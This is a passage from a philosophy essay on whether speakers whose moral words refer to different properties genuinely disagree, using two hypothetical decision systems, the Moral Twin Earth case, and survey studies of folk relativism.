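The simplest way to answer "no" is to treat "right" like "water". W's word refers to M and R's refers to C, so each system speaks truly about its own property. They don't disagree, just as the two Oscars don't disagree once they learn that their word "water" refers to different substances. Someone who gives this answer can keep Boyd's theory of reference unchanged and has to reject only premise 4 of the Moral Twin Earth argument, the judgement that the speakers genuinely disagree.

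The answer is simple, and there is also an argument for it. Once W and R replace "right" with separate words for M and C, neither believes anything that the other rejects. They still want different options, but that may not be enough for disagreement.

### The Pebblesorters

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) defends an answer of this kind with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, about a species called the Pebblesorters, who care only about making "correct" heaps of pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that the number of pebbles has to be prime. An ancient leader proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against him (91 is 7 times 13). Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19 (19 times 103 is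 1,957).

The two countries genuinely disagreed. Both used "correct" for prime heaps and one country was wrong about 1,957, so the philosopher's display was relevant to a question both were asking.

In a later essay, Yudkowsky uses "p-right" and "p-should" for the Pebblesorters' standard. A Pebblesorter thinks that one p-should split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19. A human can check the arithmetic and agree, but still see no reason to split the heap. The Pebblesorter can likewise agree that an act of mercy is right, and not care. Yudkowsky concludes that they don't disagree about what one ought to do, because a disagreement requires different beliefs about a common referent.

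Yudkowsky denies that this makes him a relativist. On his account, "right" refers rigidly to a complicated standard, rather than meaning "whatever the speaker values". The standard includes sentient beings staying alive, people being happy and free to run their own lives, and minds exploring new things. Whether something meets it is as objective as whether a heap has a prime number of pebbles. He therefore says that humans are better than Pebblesorters, although he grants that Pebblesorters are p-better than humans.

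### War, bargaining and relativism

One commenter on that later essay objected by imagining humans and Pebblesorters in a bitter war for the galaxy. The commenter argued that the war would not end if someone told the two sides that humans do what they ought and Pebblesorters do what they p-ought, and found it odd to say that "these hated enemies are in complete agreement". Yudkowsky replied by asking whether a human disagrees with natural selection. He added that game theorists study agents with different goals without assuming that argument could give them the same goals, and that "these interactions are not called 'disagreements', they are called 'games' or 'problems'".

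Another commenter thought that a fox and a rabbit disagree about whether the fox should eat the rabbit. This example seems to support Yudkowsky's view, because the two are in extreme conflict but most people would not say they disagree.

Treating W and R as players in a game also shows how they could cooperate without agreeing on what is right. A third commenter noted that agents with opposed values can cooperate unless their values are perfectly opposed. Suppose R wants as few broken constraints as possible, and the two systems have to make two decisions together. In one, breaking a constraint yields 30 extra units of welfare, and in the other it yields 2. If they toss a coin for each decision, they can expect 16 extra units and one broken constraint. If W gets its way on the larger gain and R on the smaller one, they get 30 extra units and still only one broken constraint, which is 14 units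 better for W and no worse for R.

Several commenters still thought that Yudkowsky was a relativist. A defender answered that, by the same reasoning, Yudkowsky must also be a relativist about prime numbers, since he knows that humans might care about something else. A critic replied that by Yudkowsky's standards nobody could be a relativist about anything, and compared him to someone who defines "time" as time on Earth. By this definition, if a spaceship has been travelling for five years by clocks on Earth and one year by its own, a traveller who said "one year" would be wrong, but time would be as relative as before. The defender is right about truth, because 91 isn't prime for anyone. But the critics' complaint was that, by each standard, that standard is the one to use. Yudkowsky accepts this, and doesn't think any justification of an ethical theory could persuade every possible mind.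 Street and Williamson have much the same dispute about two communities that use "good" for different properties.

Another objection is that "good" might refer to something different for every person, and then no two people could argue about whether an action was good. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how fundamentally alike people are, and one commenter thought Yudkowsky grossly overestimated their similarity.

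The Pebblesorters make the answer "no" look more obvious than it is, because nothing they value resembles morality, while W and R care about welfare and honesty, as people do. But Yudkowsky's argument depends only on what the words refer to, so if it works for the Pebblesorters, it should work for W and R too. The parable also creates a difficulty for the view that W and R disagree. Pebblesorters believe that the only justified reason to eat or have children is to sort pebbles, so their word "correct" guides their choices as thoroughly as "right" guides anyone's. If a shared practical role were enough for disagreement, the Pebblesorters would disagree with us about how to live. Anyone who thinks they don't disagree with us needs a further reason to say that W and R disagree with each other.

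### The moral lottery

Horgan and Timmons count the loss of disagreement against naturalism, while Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, counts it in naturalism's favor. Suppose ten communities all disagree about morality, and none has special evidence that it is better placed than the rest. At most one of them is right, so each has at best a 1 in 10 chance. Dogramaci calls this the moral lottery, adapting a metaphor of Street's. If we add all the moralities that evolution might have given us, our chance of being right falls to almost nothing.

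The lottery depends on the communities contradicting one another. Street imagines creatures who evolved to judge that infanticide is laudable, or that plants matter more than people. If their word expresses a different concept from our "laudable", their judgements could be true without making ours false. Dogramaci says he has a clear sense of disagreeing with his colleagues and his congressman, but not with creatures like these. He isn't even sure that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about whether it was "permissible" to remove the heart from a human sacrifice.

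He proposes instead that each moral community has its own concept, which is true of the things the community typically applies it to. He calls this Conceptual Diversity and compares it to talk about food. Aztecs said true things about avocados and nothing about olives, and Egyptians did the reverse, but explaining this difference doesn't require relativism.

Dogramaci's view differs from relativism in where the moral code comes in. R(x, y, z) stands for "x is a reason for y to do z", and m stands for a moral code. A relativist thinks that such claims are true only if a four-place relation, R(x, y, z, m), holds. In the versions that Dogramaci discusses, m is the code of the person whose reasons are in question, so if the Roman emperor Caligula values torture and is perfectly coherent, he has no reason to stop. Dogramaci keeps three places and moves the code into a subscript, Rₘ(x, y, z), where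 m is now the speaking community's code. Our code determines which relation we are talking about, just as the English language determines what "Snow is white" states, but we aren't talking about our code. What we say about Caligula's reasons is therefore true whatever he values.

An obvious worry is that, on this view, which moral concepts people have is a matter of luck, since they could easily have ended up with one they would use to praise infanticide. Dogramaci gives a reply he accepts is "complacent": when we ask whether we have the right concepts, we are using our own word "right", and its content settles the answer. The reply is consistent, but a community that praises infanticide can give the same reply word for word.

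Dogramaci also has to answer Robert Williams, who thinks that people's words and beliefs have whatever contents make them most rational. Williams imagines two people who blame others for whatever they call "wrong". Sally has weighed the evidence responsibly and come to believe a utilitarian theory, which she uses to work out what is wrong. Suzy moves directly from "this fails to maximise utility" to "this is wrong". According to Williams, Sally means what we mean by "wrong", but it is indeterminate whether Suzy does. Dogramaci replies that most people are like Suzy. Someone who looks at a pork chop and thinks it is fine to eat doesn't consult a background theory. He adds that it is controversial whether anyone could hold a false moral theory as reasonably as Sally is supposed to. The example of W and R leaves open whether they are like Sally or Suzy. If W moves directly from the welfare figures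 to "right", then on Williams's theory it is indeterminate whether W and R share a subject.

Whether Dogramaci has defended realism depends on what realists want. He wants moral truths that are absolute, independent of our minds and easily known. Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, argues that realists are also committed to "invariantism", the claim that people on different sides of serious moral disputes refer to the same properties. Horn thinks a view without it could satisfy all the other conditions and still fail to make morality objective in the way realists believe it is. Dogramaci can accept invariantism for disputes within a community, but not for every dispute between communities.

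### Filling in the other planet

David Merli argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* that the speakers may only seem to disagree because the story leaves so much out. On Boyd's theory, what "right" refers to depends on features of a practice, such as people's settled judgements about cases and their ways of handling disputes. If Twin Earthers were like us in all these respects, and nothing else interfered, they would end up saying the same things about right actions as we do, so their practice must already differ from ours. A small difference is probably not enough to change what "right" refers to, because Horgan and Timmons grant for the sake of argument that one family of properties regulates moral words for all human beings, however much they disagree. Merli thinks that once readers imagine a practice different enough to change the reference, they will be less sure that its members disagree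 with us.

A critic could describe a long series of planets, each slightly different from the one before. Somewhere in the series "right" would have to start referring to a different property, although nobody would notice a difference between neighbouring planets. Merli replies that our judgements become weaker and less significant as the planets become less like ours, so they may count for little by the time the reference changes.

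Similar guesswork may partly explain the impression that W and R disagree. Readers probably imagine W as a human utilitarian who feels the pull of honesty and overrides it, but the description doesn't mention any such feeling. W may not care about a deception at all apart from its effects on welfare. Some readers will then find it harder to see W as R's opponent in a moral argument, though others will not, since W still chooses, advises and criticises.

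Levy (2011) argues in *Moore on Twin Earth* that the Twin Earthers either actually agree with us or aren't making moral judgements at all, depending on why they differ from us. If they condemned every broken promise because broken promises on their planet usually lead to famine, they might share our morality and apply it in harsher conditions. If they followed their rules as people follow the rules of chess, we might doubt that the rules were a morality. Neither description fits W and R well. They face the same options and accept the same figures, so they can't be applying a shared morality to different conditions. It would also be hard to say which of them wasn't a moral thinker, since utilitarians and Kantians would probably pick different ones.

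Another of Merli's arguments accepts the story as Horgan and Timmons tell it. If Earth's moralists reflected ideally well, they would consider everything in favour of Td, reject it and settle on Tc. Merli thinks that these improved moralists would deny that the Twin Earthers meant the same as they did by "right". He concludes that we should trust their judgement over our own and discard our impression that the words mean the same. He thinks we have that impression because Tc and Td each capture part of our present, unrefined moral thinking. He accepts that the argument works only if the two theories are quite different, because the improved moralists would take two very similar theories to be about the same thing.

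The doubtful step is the prediction about what the improved moralists would say. People who give up Kantian ethics usually decide that Kantians are wrong, not that they were talking about something else. However, Merli also suggests that a conflict might remain in the final decision about what to do, so he doesn't rely entirely on denying the disagreement.

### Rubin's resistance

In *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, Michael Rubin defends Horgan and Timmons against critics who say realists should accept that people on the two planets don't disagree. These critics have to explain why the two groups seem to disagree. Some say that readers miss hidden details of the case, and others attribute the impression to readers' epistemic limitations. Rubin argues that neither explanation defeats the Moral Twin Earth argument. He treats the judgement that the two groups disagree as a considered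 one, so a critic needs to do more than show that first impressions can mislead.

The example of W and R seems to support him. Readers learn from it what governs each verdict, that both systems know all the figures, and that reflection won't make the verdicts converge. Those who still think the systems disagree can hardly be overlooking these facts.

Explaining away the impression of disagreement would not rescue the causal theory. In *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, Sinhababu imagines a traveller who wakes in hospital after a spaceship crash and thinks it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save several others. Investigators then discover that the ship came from a planet where total happiness regulates moral words, so the crash must have scrambled the traveller's moral judgement. On a causal theory, the traveller should conclude from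 the ship's origin that pushing the man is right. This seems a very strange way to find out. The objection concerns a single person's thoughts, so it does not depend on a disagreement between two people.

### Why argue, and with whom?

If W and R are only talking past each other, it is hard to see why they would argue. The Oscars stop arguing once they learn that there are two liquids. W tells R that option 2 would lose four units of welfare and that R should therefore change its verdict, which is different from the offers and threats that players make in a game. If R's word refers to C, the loss has no bearing on whether R's verdict is true. Someone who answers "no" could say that W argues from habit, or because the two words sound alike, but W is supposed to be fully informed. W might be trying to change what R does or how R uses the word, but then the conflict would be about plans or usage,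 and many philosophers would call that a disagreement. Someone who answers "no" could also predict that W and R would drop the word "right" and start bargaining. Perhaps W and R would, but Putnam and Nozick understood each other's standards well and kept arguing.

The position also needs an account of what separates one moral community from another. Dogramaci assigns concepts to whole communities because individuals defer to their community about what words mean. This lets him say that a racist congressman is mistaken, rather than speaking truly with a concept of his own. But he admits that the boundaries are "hard to specify". If each faction counts as a community, the congressman and his supporters might be right by their own concept, but if all of humanity is one community, then the Aztecs and the Egyptians contradicted each other and the lottery problem returns.

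Reformers are a problem wherever a community's boundary lies. In a society where almost everyone called slavery permissible, the word "permissible" would seem to be true of slavery, and the first abolitionist would have been wrong. Dogramaci could reply that a community's concept depends on how people use the word over a long time, which might include later generations who agreed with the abolitionist. He would then have to say how long and whose descendants count. The same question arises for W and R. If they belong to one community, "right" refers to the same thing for both, and at least one of them is mistaken about option 1.

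## The view that the disagreement is about what to do

If W and R stopped using the word "right", W would still choose option 1 and R would still choose option 2. Expressivists think the two systems disagree about which option to choose. On their view, a moral judgement mainly settles what to do, or how to feel about what people do, so W and R can disagree whatever "right" refers to. Expressivists accept premise 4 of the Moral Twin Earth argument, that the speakers genuinely disagree, but reject the assumption behind premise 1, that moral words work by referring to properties.

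### Disagreement in attitude

The flatmates who quarrel over their thermostat disagree in attitude, in Stevenson's sense. *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier 2009) repeats Stevenson's own example, in which two friends are planning an evening out. One suggests the cinema and the other wants to hear a symphony, and neither has said anything false.

People can also want incompatible things without disagreeing, as when two tennis players each want to win their match. According to *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists* (Bernard 2025), Stevenson excluded such cases by requiring that at least one party have a motive for changing or questioning the other's attitude. Bernard objects that this excludes too much. In an example he takes from John MacFarlane, the ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians disagreed about whether to burn or bury the dead before either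 people had heard of the other's customs. Simon Blackburn's version of the view has trouble with the same example, because he compares moral disagreement to a couple deciding whether to allow smoking in their house, and the Greeks and the Indians had no joint decision to make.

### Disagreement in plan

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard explains moral disagreement in terms of plans. *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard 2007) treats thinking about what one ought to do as thinking about what to do. To think an act morally wrong, and not just silly or imprudent, is roughly to think that it warrants resentment from other people and guilt in the person who did it. Nobody chooses to feel resentment, but judging whether it is warranted works somewhat like planning. Someone who resents a friend for taking a piece of cake may reflect that the friend had a right to it, and the resentment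 may then fade.

These plans cover circumstances that the planner will never be in. In an example of Gibbard's that Bernard discusses, Caesar is deciding whether to go to the Senate on the Ides of March. Brutus wants him to go, but thinks that Caesar ought not to, because it isn't in Caesar's interest. For Gibbard, this means that Brutus plans to stay away if he is ever in exactly Caesar's position. Caesar plans to go, so they disagree about what Caesar ought to do even though both want him to go.

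Gibbard also has a formal model, which Dreier sets out. A hyperplan is a contingency plan with a choice for every possible circumstance. Nobody has one, but we can represent a person's planning by the set of hyperplans that it leaves open. Two judgements about what to do conflict if no hyperplan is compatible with both.

Suppose again that W and R work for different organisations, and that each has to choose between options 1 and 2. If these were the only possible circumstances, there would be four hyperplans. Let (1, 2) be the plan to choose option 1 in W's position and option 2 in R's. W thinks that anyone in either position ought to choose option 1, so it allows only (1, 1). R thinks that anyone in either position ought to choose option 2, so it allows only (2, 2). No plan is acceptable to both, so W and R disagree even though they never compete over a decision. If each system had a view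 only about its own position, W would allow (1, 1) and (1, 2), and R would allow (1, 2) and (2, 2). They could both accept (1, 2), so they wouldn't disagree.

The model can't yet represent the view of a system, S, that has considered both options and thinks either would be fine. S disagrees with W, which thinks that one ought to choose option 1, but S doesn't plan to choose option 2. A set containing both hyperplans that choose option 1 and hyperplans that choose option 2 doesn't represent S's view either, because it represents someone who hasn't decided. Dreier calls this the Negation Problem. Gibbard suggests an answer by dividing planning into two stages. People first form preferences, and then, if they like several options equally, they pick one. To think an option okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. S has ruled out preferring option 1 to option 2, while W does prefer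 it, so nobody could consistently hold both views. R also needs judgements like S's, since several options may break no constraint.

### Beliefs that don't describe anything

Horgan and Timmons offer their own expressivist theory in place of the naturalism they attack. Most earlier expressivists denied that moral judgements are beliefs. In *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism* (2000), Horgan and Timmons argue that philosophers on both sides had wrongly assumed that every belief represents the world as being a certain way. Anyone who accepts this assumption has to choose between two unattractive views, either that moral judgements describe moral facts or that they aren't really beliefs, even though people use them as premises and can't help making them in the light of their evidence.

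Horgan and Timmons propose instead that people can commit themselves to the same content in two ways. Someone who believes that Bertie will mail the parcel has an "is-commitment" to Bertie's mailing it, and someone who believes that he ought to mail it has an "ought-commitment" to the same thing. Both are beliefs, but an ought-commitment doesn't describe anything. In a later paper, *Gripped by authority* (2018), they add that people typically experience moral judgements as having an authority that doesn't depend on convention or on what they already want.

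On this theory, W has an ought-commitment to choosing option 1, and R has an ought-commitment to not choosing it. They have contrary moral beliefs even though they agree on every fact. This fits how people ordinarily talk about moral disagreement. But calling these commitments beliefs doesn't yet explain why they conflict, and Horgan and Timmons need to explain that as much as Gibbard does.

### Naturalism with an expressivist final step

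A naturalist can accept part of the expressivist view. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli suggests keeping naturalism about words like "right" and being an expressivist only about what Gibbard called "the last ought before action". Morality is one consideration among several, along with prudence and money. Merli points out that someone might call a trip "financially crazy" to persuade a friend either to stay at home or to be reckless and go. The financial claim is the same, but the recommendations are opposite. Similarly, someone who has worked out what is right still has to settle whether it always makes sense to do what is right, though the answer may be yes.

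If Merli is correct, W's and R's statements about whether option 1 is right can both be true. W and R disagree when W concludes that option 1 is the thing to do and R concludes that it isn't. The naturalist can therefore keep Boyd's theory of reference and still say that W and R disagree. But on this view they don't disagree about what is *right*, which is what the inhabitants of the two planets seemed to disagree about.

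In *Normative reference as a normative question*, Golub combines naturalism and expressivism in the meaning of a single word. "Genocide is wrong" expresses disapproval of actions that have a certain property, together with a belief that genocide has it. For a utilitarian the property might be failing to maximise utility, and for an egoist it might be harming the speaker's own interests. They still share the concept of wrongness because it has the same practical role for both. They disagree because their attitudes conflict.

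Golub thinks that asking what "wrong" refers to on Moral Twin Earth is equivalent to asking which actions are wrong there, and that only moral philosophy can answer this. On his view, W and R might refer to the same property with "right", even though W would take it to be M and R would take it to be C. Golub accepts that people could be badly mistaken about what their own moral words refer to, although he finds this implausible for ordinary descriptive words. Boyd thought that visitors without any moral commitments could in principle discover what human moral words refer to. On Golub's view they couldn't, and an observer with no moral opinions couldn't discover what W's and R's moral words refer to either.

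### Why isn't this a mere difference?

People who differ don't always disagree. Dreier imagines a game in which players with headaches may say "It is throbby in here" and players without headaches may deny it. Even if the rules let them challenge and defend these remarks, the players wouldn't disagree about anything. He asks why we should think that people with different plans disagree if these players don't.

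The hyperplan model doesn't resolve this. It shows that a single planner couldn't accept both W's judgement and R's, but W and R are different planners. Someone in Canberra may say that Sydney is nearby while someone in Boston says that it isn't. Nobody could accept both statements at one time and place, but the two speakers don't disagree.

A natural suggestion is that people disagree when their plans can't all be carried out. Dreier shows that this works in some cases and fails in others. If one person thinks we ought to save the whales and another thinks we ought to spend the money on something else, neither can succeed unless the other fails. But suppose two people have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller left. One thinks that people ought to put up with pain, and the other thinks that they ought to take medicine. They disagree, but both plans can be carried out because only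 one of them wants the dose. If they came to agree that everyone should take medicine, their plans would conflict, because both would want the dose.

Gibbard answers that people benefit from planning together. As Bernard explains, Caesar has a reason to consider Brutus's plan for Caesar's position because Brutus knows about the conspiracy. Caesar can't adopt that plan without giving up his own. Michael Ridge objects that this makes disagreement depend on whether discussion is worthwhile. Bernard adds that people have little reason to consult an amoralist about how to live, but may disagree with the amoralist more than with anyone else. The objection is especially serious for W and R, since by stipulation neither could learn anything from the other that would change its verdict. On Gibbard's account, they may have reached an impasse rather than a disagreement.

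Ridge instead asks what advice people would give if they were honest, candid and free of hypocrisy. W and R would give incompatible advice about option 1, so they disagree. Bernard reports the worry that advice free of hypocrisy may simply be advice to do what the adviser would do in the same position. Ridge would then be relying on Gibbard's contingency plans again.

Dreier tentatively proposes that someone else's attitude disagrees with mine if I couldn't add it to my own without changing my mind. Bernard describes an apparent counterexample to a similar proposal. Two friends agree that whoever arrives first will buy them both the same flavour of ice cream, and that any flavour will do. One arbitrarily plans to buy vanilla and the other chocolate. No single person could have both plans, but the friends don't disagree. Gibbard's distinction between preferring and picking seems to help, because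 each friend has only picked a flavour, whereas W and R each prefer the option they choose.

Dreier doesn't think he has solved the problem. He also warns expressivists not to treat disagreement as a basic notion that needs no explanation, because the ordinary notion might require a proposition that one side accepts and the other rejects. Expressivists can reply that disagreement in belief needs explaining too. The philosopher Paul Horwich suggests that contradictory beliefs clash because they tend to lead people to conflicting decisions. If so, conflicting plans are a more direct form of the same clash. But Horwich's explanation also relies on practical conflict, so the case of the last painkiller is a problem for it too.

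### A system whose moral words don't guide its choices

A system V could apply "right" to the same options as W but always choose the cheapest one and never praise or criticise anyone. If calling something right is planning to do it, V isn't making moral judgements, and its statement that option 1 is right doesn't put it in disagreement with R. This seems reasonable for a system that only attaches labels, but it is harder to accept about a person who says "I know it's wrong, but I don't care." Merli mentions people who decide by thinking about beauty or their own interests. He thinks we might accuse them of moral failings, but it isn't clear that they are incoherent. Horgan and Timmons leave some room for such people by saying only that moral judgements *typically* dispose us to act.

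If option 2 is the cheapest, V chooses it. On Merli's mixed view, V and W then disagree about what to do, although they agree that option 1 is right and both use "right" to refer to M. V and R make the same choice, although they make opposite statements about whether option 1 is right.

Gibbard says that any being who thinks about what to do answers questions about what it ought to do, at least implicitly, but he ties specifically *moral* judgements to guilt and resentment. The description of W and R doesn't imply that either system has these feelings. If they don't, they can still disagree about what to do, but it is unclear whether Gibbard could call this a moral disagreement. To do so, he might have to count a disposition to criticise as a kind of resentment.

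### Eklund's alternative normative concepts

Some philosophers have reached a similar conclusion without an expressivist theory of meaning. Matti Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* is about "ardent" realists, who hold that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting. *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2021) reconstructs his argument. Suppose that, as on Moral Twin Earth, another community uses the word "right" to settle decisions, as we do, but their word refers to a different property. An ardent realist will want to know which community's word, if either, matches what reality favours.

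This question is hard to ask, because if we ask which acts are *really* right, we are asking about the property our word refers to, and the other community would be asking about the property theirs refers to. Eklund concludes that ardent realists must deny that such a community is possible, and must hold, as Wedgwood does, that a word's normative role is enough to fix what it refers to. Eklund stays neutral on whether this is true. Schroeter and Schroeter argue that it is false, because a word's role in motivating and guiding people gives an interpreter too little information to select one property.

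### The new open question

Clarke-Doane argues that realists have a problem even if they can explain what moral words refer to. He grants Williamson that there are mind-independent facts about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. Suppose a visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows that we ought to kill one person to save five, and also that we "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" stands for the property that the locals' word refers to. The visitor still has to decide whether to kill the one. The fact that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't settle this, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do.

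Clarke-Doane's "new open question", unlike Moore's, remains open after someone has found out what is good, or what they ought to do. It also doesn't depend on semantics. Suppose reference magnetism is true, W and R both use "right" for some deeper property N, and only option 2 has N. If W learned this, it would have to admit that it had been wrong to call option 1 right, but it could still ask whether to choose option 1 for the sake of four more units of welfare.

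In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) connects this view with the persistence of moral disagreement. If people who argue about morality were only seeking the truth, we might expect them all to become agnostic when they couldn't settle a question. Drawing on Horwich, he suggests that they keep disagreeing because they are in conflict about what to do.

### Four replies, and where a realist can resist

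Clarke-Doane considers four replies on Williamson's behalf:

- Some realists hold that people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. Clarke-Doane answers that his question is about deliberation. A visitor who knew all the facts would still have to decide which of them to act on, however motivated the visitor felt.
- "Ought" may refer to a deeper property than "ought-twin" does, or in Clarke-Doane's term a more natural one. If naturalness isn't itself normative, he replies, it has no bearing on what to do. He borrows an example from Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different properties. One community's word happens to track a chemical element in food, but this doesn't show that its members have better taste. If naturalness is normative, it has a twin too, and someone has to decide which of the two to follow.
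- Perhaps there are very few properties, and "ought-twin" doesn't refer to one. Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to say that properties are this scarce but include normative ones. He adds that people could still ask whether to be guided by the normative properties that exist. He quotes Blackburn: "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."
- Knowing what one ought to do may simply *be* settling what to do. If settling is a factual relation, Clarke-Doane says, there is also a "settling-twin" relation. If it is a practical commitment, no further question arises, but the realist has conceded that something other than knowledge of a fact settles what to do.

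The reply from naturalness, for which Clarke-Doane cites van Roojen and a 2017 paper by David Enoch and Tristram McPherson, gives a realist some grounds for resisting. Anyone can define a twin of naturalness, but it doesn't follow that the twin marks an equally deep division in reality. A realist who thinks that reality favours some choices can say that "ought" and "ought-twin" never had equal standing. Clarke-Doane would ask why depth should matter to someone making a choice. The two sides would then be arguing about whether reality can favour a choice at all, which the existence of twin properties doesn't settle.

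A realist can also question whether deciding what to do requires moral knowledge. Clarke-Doane quotes a 2025 article by Sarah McGrath, who suggests that practical deliberation may go directly from the underlying reasons to a conclusion about what to do. In Clarke-Doane's example, someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that help is possible, but not that helping would be good. The role of moral theories would then be "explaining why the things to do are the things to do". Clarke-Doane thinks that this would make moral theory no more practical than psychology. A realist might accept that, since a theory can be true without being a guide to action. But W and R already have the same underlying facts about welfare and constraints, and they draw opposite conclusions from them.

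## How far judgements about imagined cases can be trusted

Horgan and Timmons treat the impression that the Earth visitor and the Twin Earther disagree as evidence about what moral words mean. People who think the visitor and the Twin Earther talk past each other have to explain this impression away, and most of the other positions are meant to accommodate it. But philosophers disagree about how much weight to give an impression about an imaginary conversation between people from different planets.

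### What competent speakers know

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, accepts for the sake of argument that readers think the two speakers disagree, but argues that this is no evidence of what "right" means. A semantic theory of English has to explain how people use English to communicate, coordinate and collect information. Linguists test such theories against what English speakers say and which uses of a word they find acceptable. Readers of the Moral Twin Earth story instead have to judge whether an English word means the same as a word in a language that they don't speak and that doesn't exist.

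Although Horgan and Timmons modelled their story on Putnam's, Dowell argues that we can consistently trust our judgement that XYZ isn't water and distrust this one, because the two are of different kinds. "XYZ isn't water" is about a liquid, and people who say it may be showing that they implicitly know what it takes for something to be water. "Their word means the same as ours" is about words, and someone could know exactly what counts as water without knowing how similar two words in different languages must be to share a meaning.

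Nobody expects this further knowledge from people who use the word "elm". A person who speaks only English can use it to describe a street, but couldn't say which words in unknown languages mean "elm" after hearing how people use them. Moral words would have to be an exception, even though children learn them early. Dowell draws on the psychologist Paul Bloom's work to show how little children need in order to learn a word. The average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school and learned many of them from a single encounter. A blind child who knows water only from baths and cups might recognise it by its taste and feel. That is enough for the child to talk about water with other people at home, though it might fail elsewhere. It would be surprising if the same child, in learning "right", acquired "the skills of a field linguist engaged in radical translation".

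Dowell also describes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of reference, which naturalists could adopt in place of Putnam's. On this theory, the meaning of a signal depends on what has kept it in use. Beavers slap the water with their tails when alarmed. Most slaps are false alarms, but the habit survives because slaps make other beavers take cover, which sometimes saves them from real danger, so a slap means danger. If moral words work similarly, whether two communities' words refer to the same thing depends on each word's history, which competent speakers may know nothing about.

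Dowell's argument removes the support for premise 4 of the Moral Twin Earth argument, the claim that the visitor and the Twin Earther genuinely disagree. It doesn't show that they agree or that they talk past each other. This helps Boyd, but it also weakens his rivals' case. Expressivists and defenders of shared reference often count their ability to explain the disagreement in their favour, and they need other reasons for their views if the judgement that there is a disagreement is worthless as evidence.

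The notes to *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (Jesse Hambly, 2024) include an objection to Dowell from van Roojen. Translators judge whether words in different languages share a meaning, and van Roojen points out that their judgements can be good evidence even if they don't come from competence in Dowell's sense. Hambly expects Dowell to answer that field linguists have the relevant skill and philosophers don't, and hopes that someone will ask some field linguists about Moral Twin Earth.

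The other objection starts from Dowell's own view that a theory of meaning should explain communication. If everybody uses and interprets a word as if it referred to one thing, a theory that implies it refers to something else would do a poor job of explaining what people communicate with it. So how speakers are disposed to interpret each other must be relevant to what their words mean. This seems right about speakers of one language, but the two planets have never been in contact. If the visitor and the local began to interpret each other's "right" as the same word, a defender of Dowell could say that they were starting a new shared practice, which doesn't reveal what the words meant before.

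### Sonderholm's debunking argument

Jorn Sonderholm also challenged the judgement in a 2013 article. According to *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* (Horgan and Timmons, 2015), he offers an explanation of the judgement that is compatible with Boyd's theory and concludes that the judgement is unreliable. If readers would think that the visitor and the local disagreed even if Boyd were right, their thinking so is no evidence that he is wrong. Similarly, a straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, so its looking bent there is no evidence that it is bent.

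Horgan and Timmons reply that the best explanation of the judgement supports trusting it. They argue that if Boyd's theory were correct, competent speakers who heard the story should think the dispute merely verbal, but these speakers don't.

Whether a debunking argument succeeds depends on how it explains the judgement. A naturalist might appeal to habit. Everyone we have heard arguing about right and wrong was human, and on Boyd's theory humans generally refer to the same thing with their moral words, so we may assume that Twin Earthers refer to it too. But every sample of water we have come across was H2O, and philosophers still say that the two Oscars refer to different liquids. A better explanation would apply to "right" but not to "water". Perhaps readers notice that the visitor and the local favour incompatible choices, and mistake this practical conflict for a conflict of belief.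 That error is more plausible, but an expressivist would say that the practical conflict is itself a real disagreement, so the readers made no mistake.

### What ordinary people say about moral conflicts

Philosophers have mostly consulted their own judgements, but psychologists have asked other people about similar cases. Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave participants statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste. One moral statement was that it is wrong to consciously discriminate against someone on the basis of race. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement, and were then told that another participant held the opposite view. Participants could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, that they themselves might be mistaken and the other person correct, or something else. In the moral cases, 70 per cent said that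 the other person was surely mistaken. More may have thought the question had a single correct answer, because those who said they might be mistaken themselves could have thought so too.

The result suits realists who think moral disagreements involve contradictory beliefs. But participants presumably imagined someone much like themselves, so it is weak evidence about how they would judge Twin Earthers. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), compare this to a disagreement about whether January is a winter month. If one person says yes and another says no, most Americans will think one of them is wrong, until they learn that one lives in Australia.

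To find out whether moral judgements behave in the same way, they described actions such as testing a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. One of the participant's classmates thought the action wrong, while someone else, who was either a fellow student, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or an extraterrestrial called a Pentar, thought it permissible. Pentars have no interest in friendship or love, and mainly want to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. Among 223 students in New York, the average rating was 5.4 for the fellow student, 4.4 for the tribesman and 3.2 for the Pentar.

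Follow-up studies answered several obvious doubts:

- American students might think it rude to call people from other cultures wrong, but 151 students in Singapore showed a similar pattern.
- When 61 students saw all three versions side by side, they still gave different ratings, so they apparently didn't regard the difference as a slip.
- In a study of 88 students, the average was only 3.3 when a classmate and a tribesman differed over moral questions, but 5.5 when they differed over questions such as whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. The participants were therefore not relativists about everything.
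- A further 90 students answered questions about the truth of the two beliefs or about the reasons for them. They were less inclined to say that one moral belief must be incorrect than that one factual belief must be, but more inclined to say that someone lacked a good reason for a moral belief. They seem to have distinguished between being wrong and being unreasonable.

Answers varied widely around these averages, even among participants who read the same story. In the New York study, the standard deviation for the Pentar was 2.28 on a seven-point scale.

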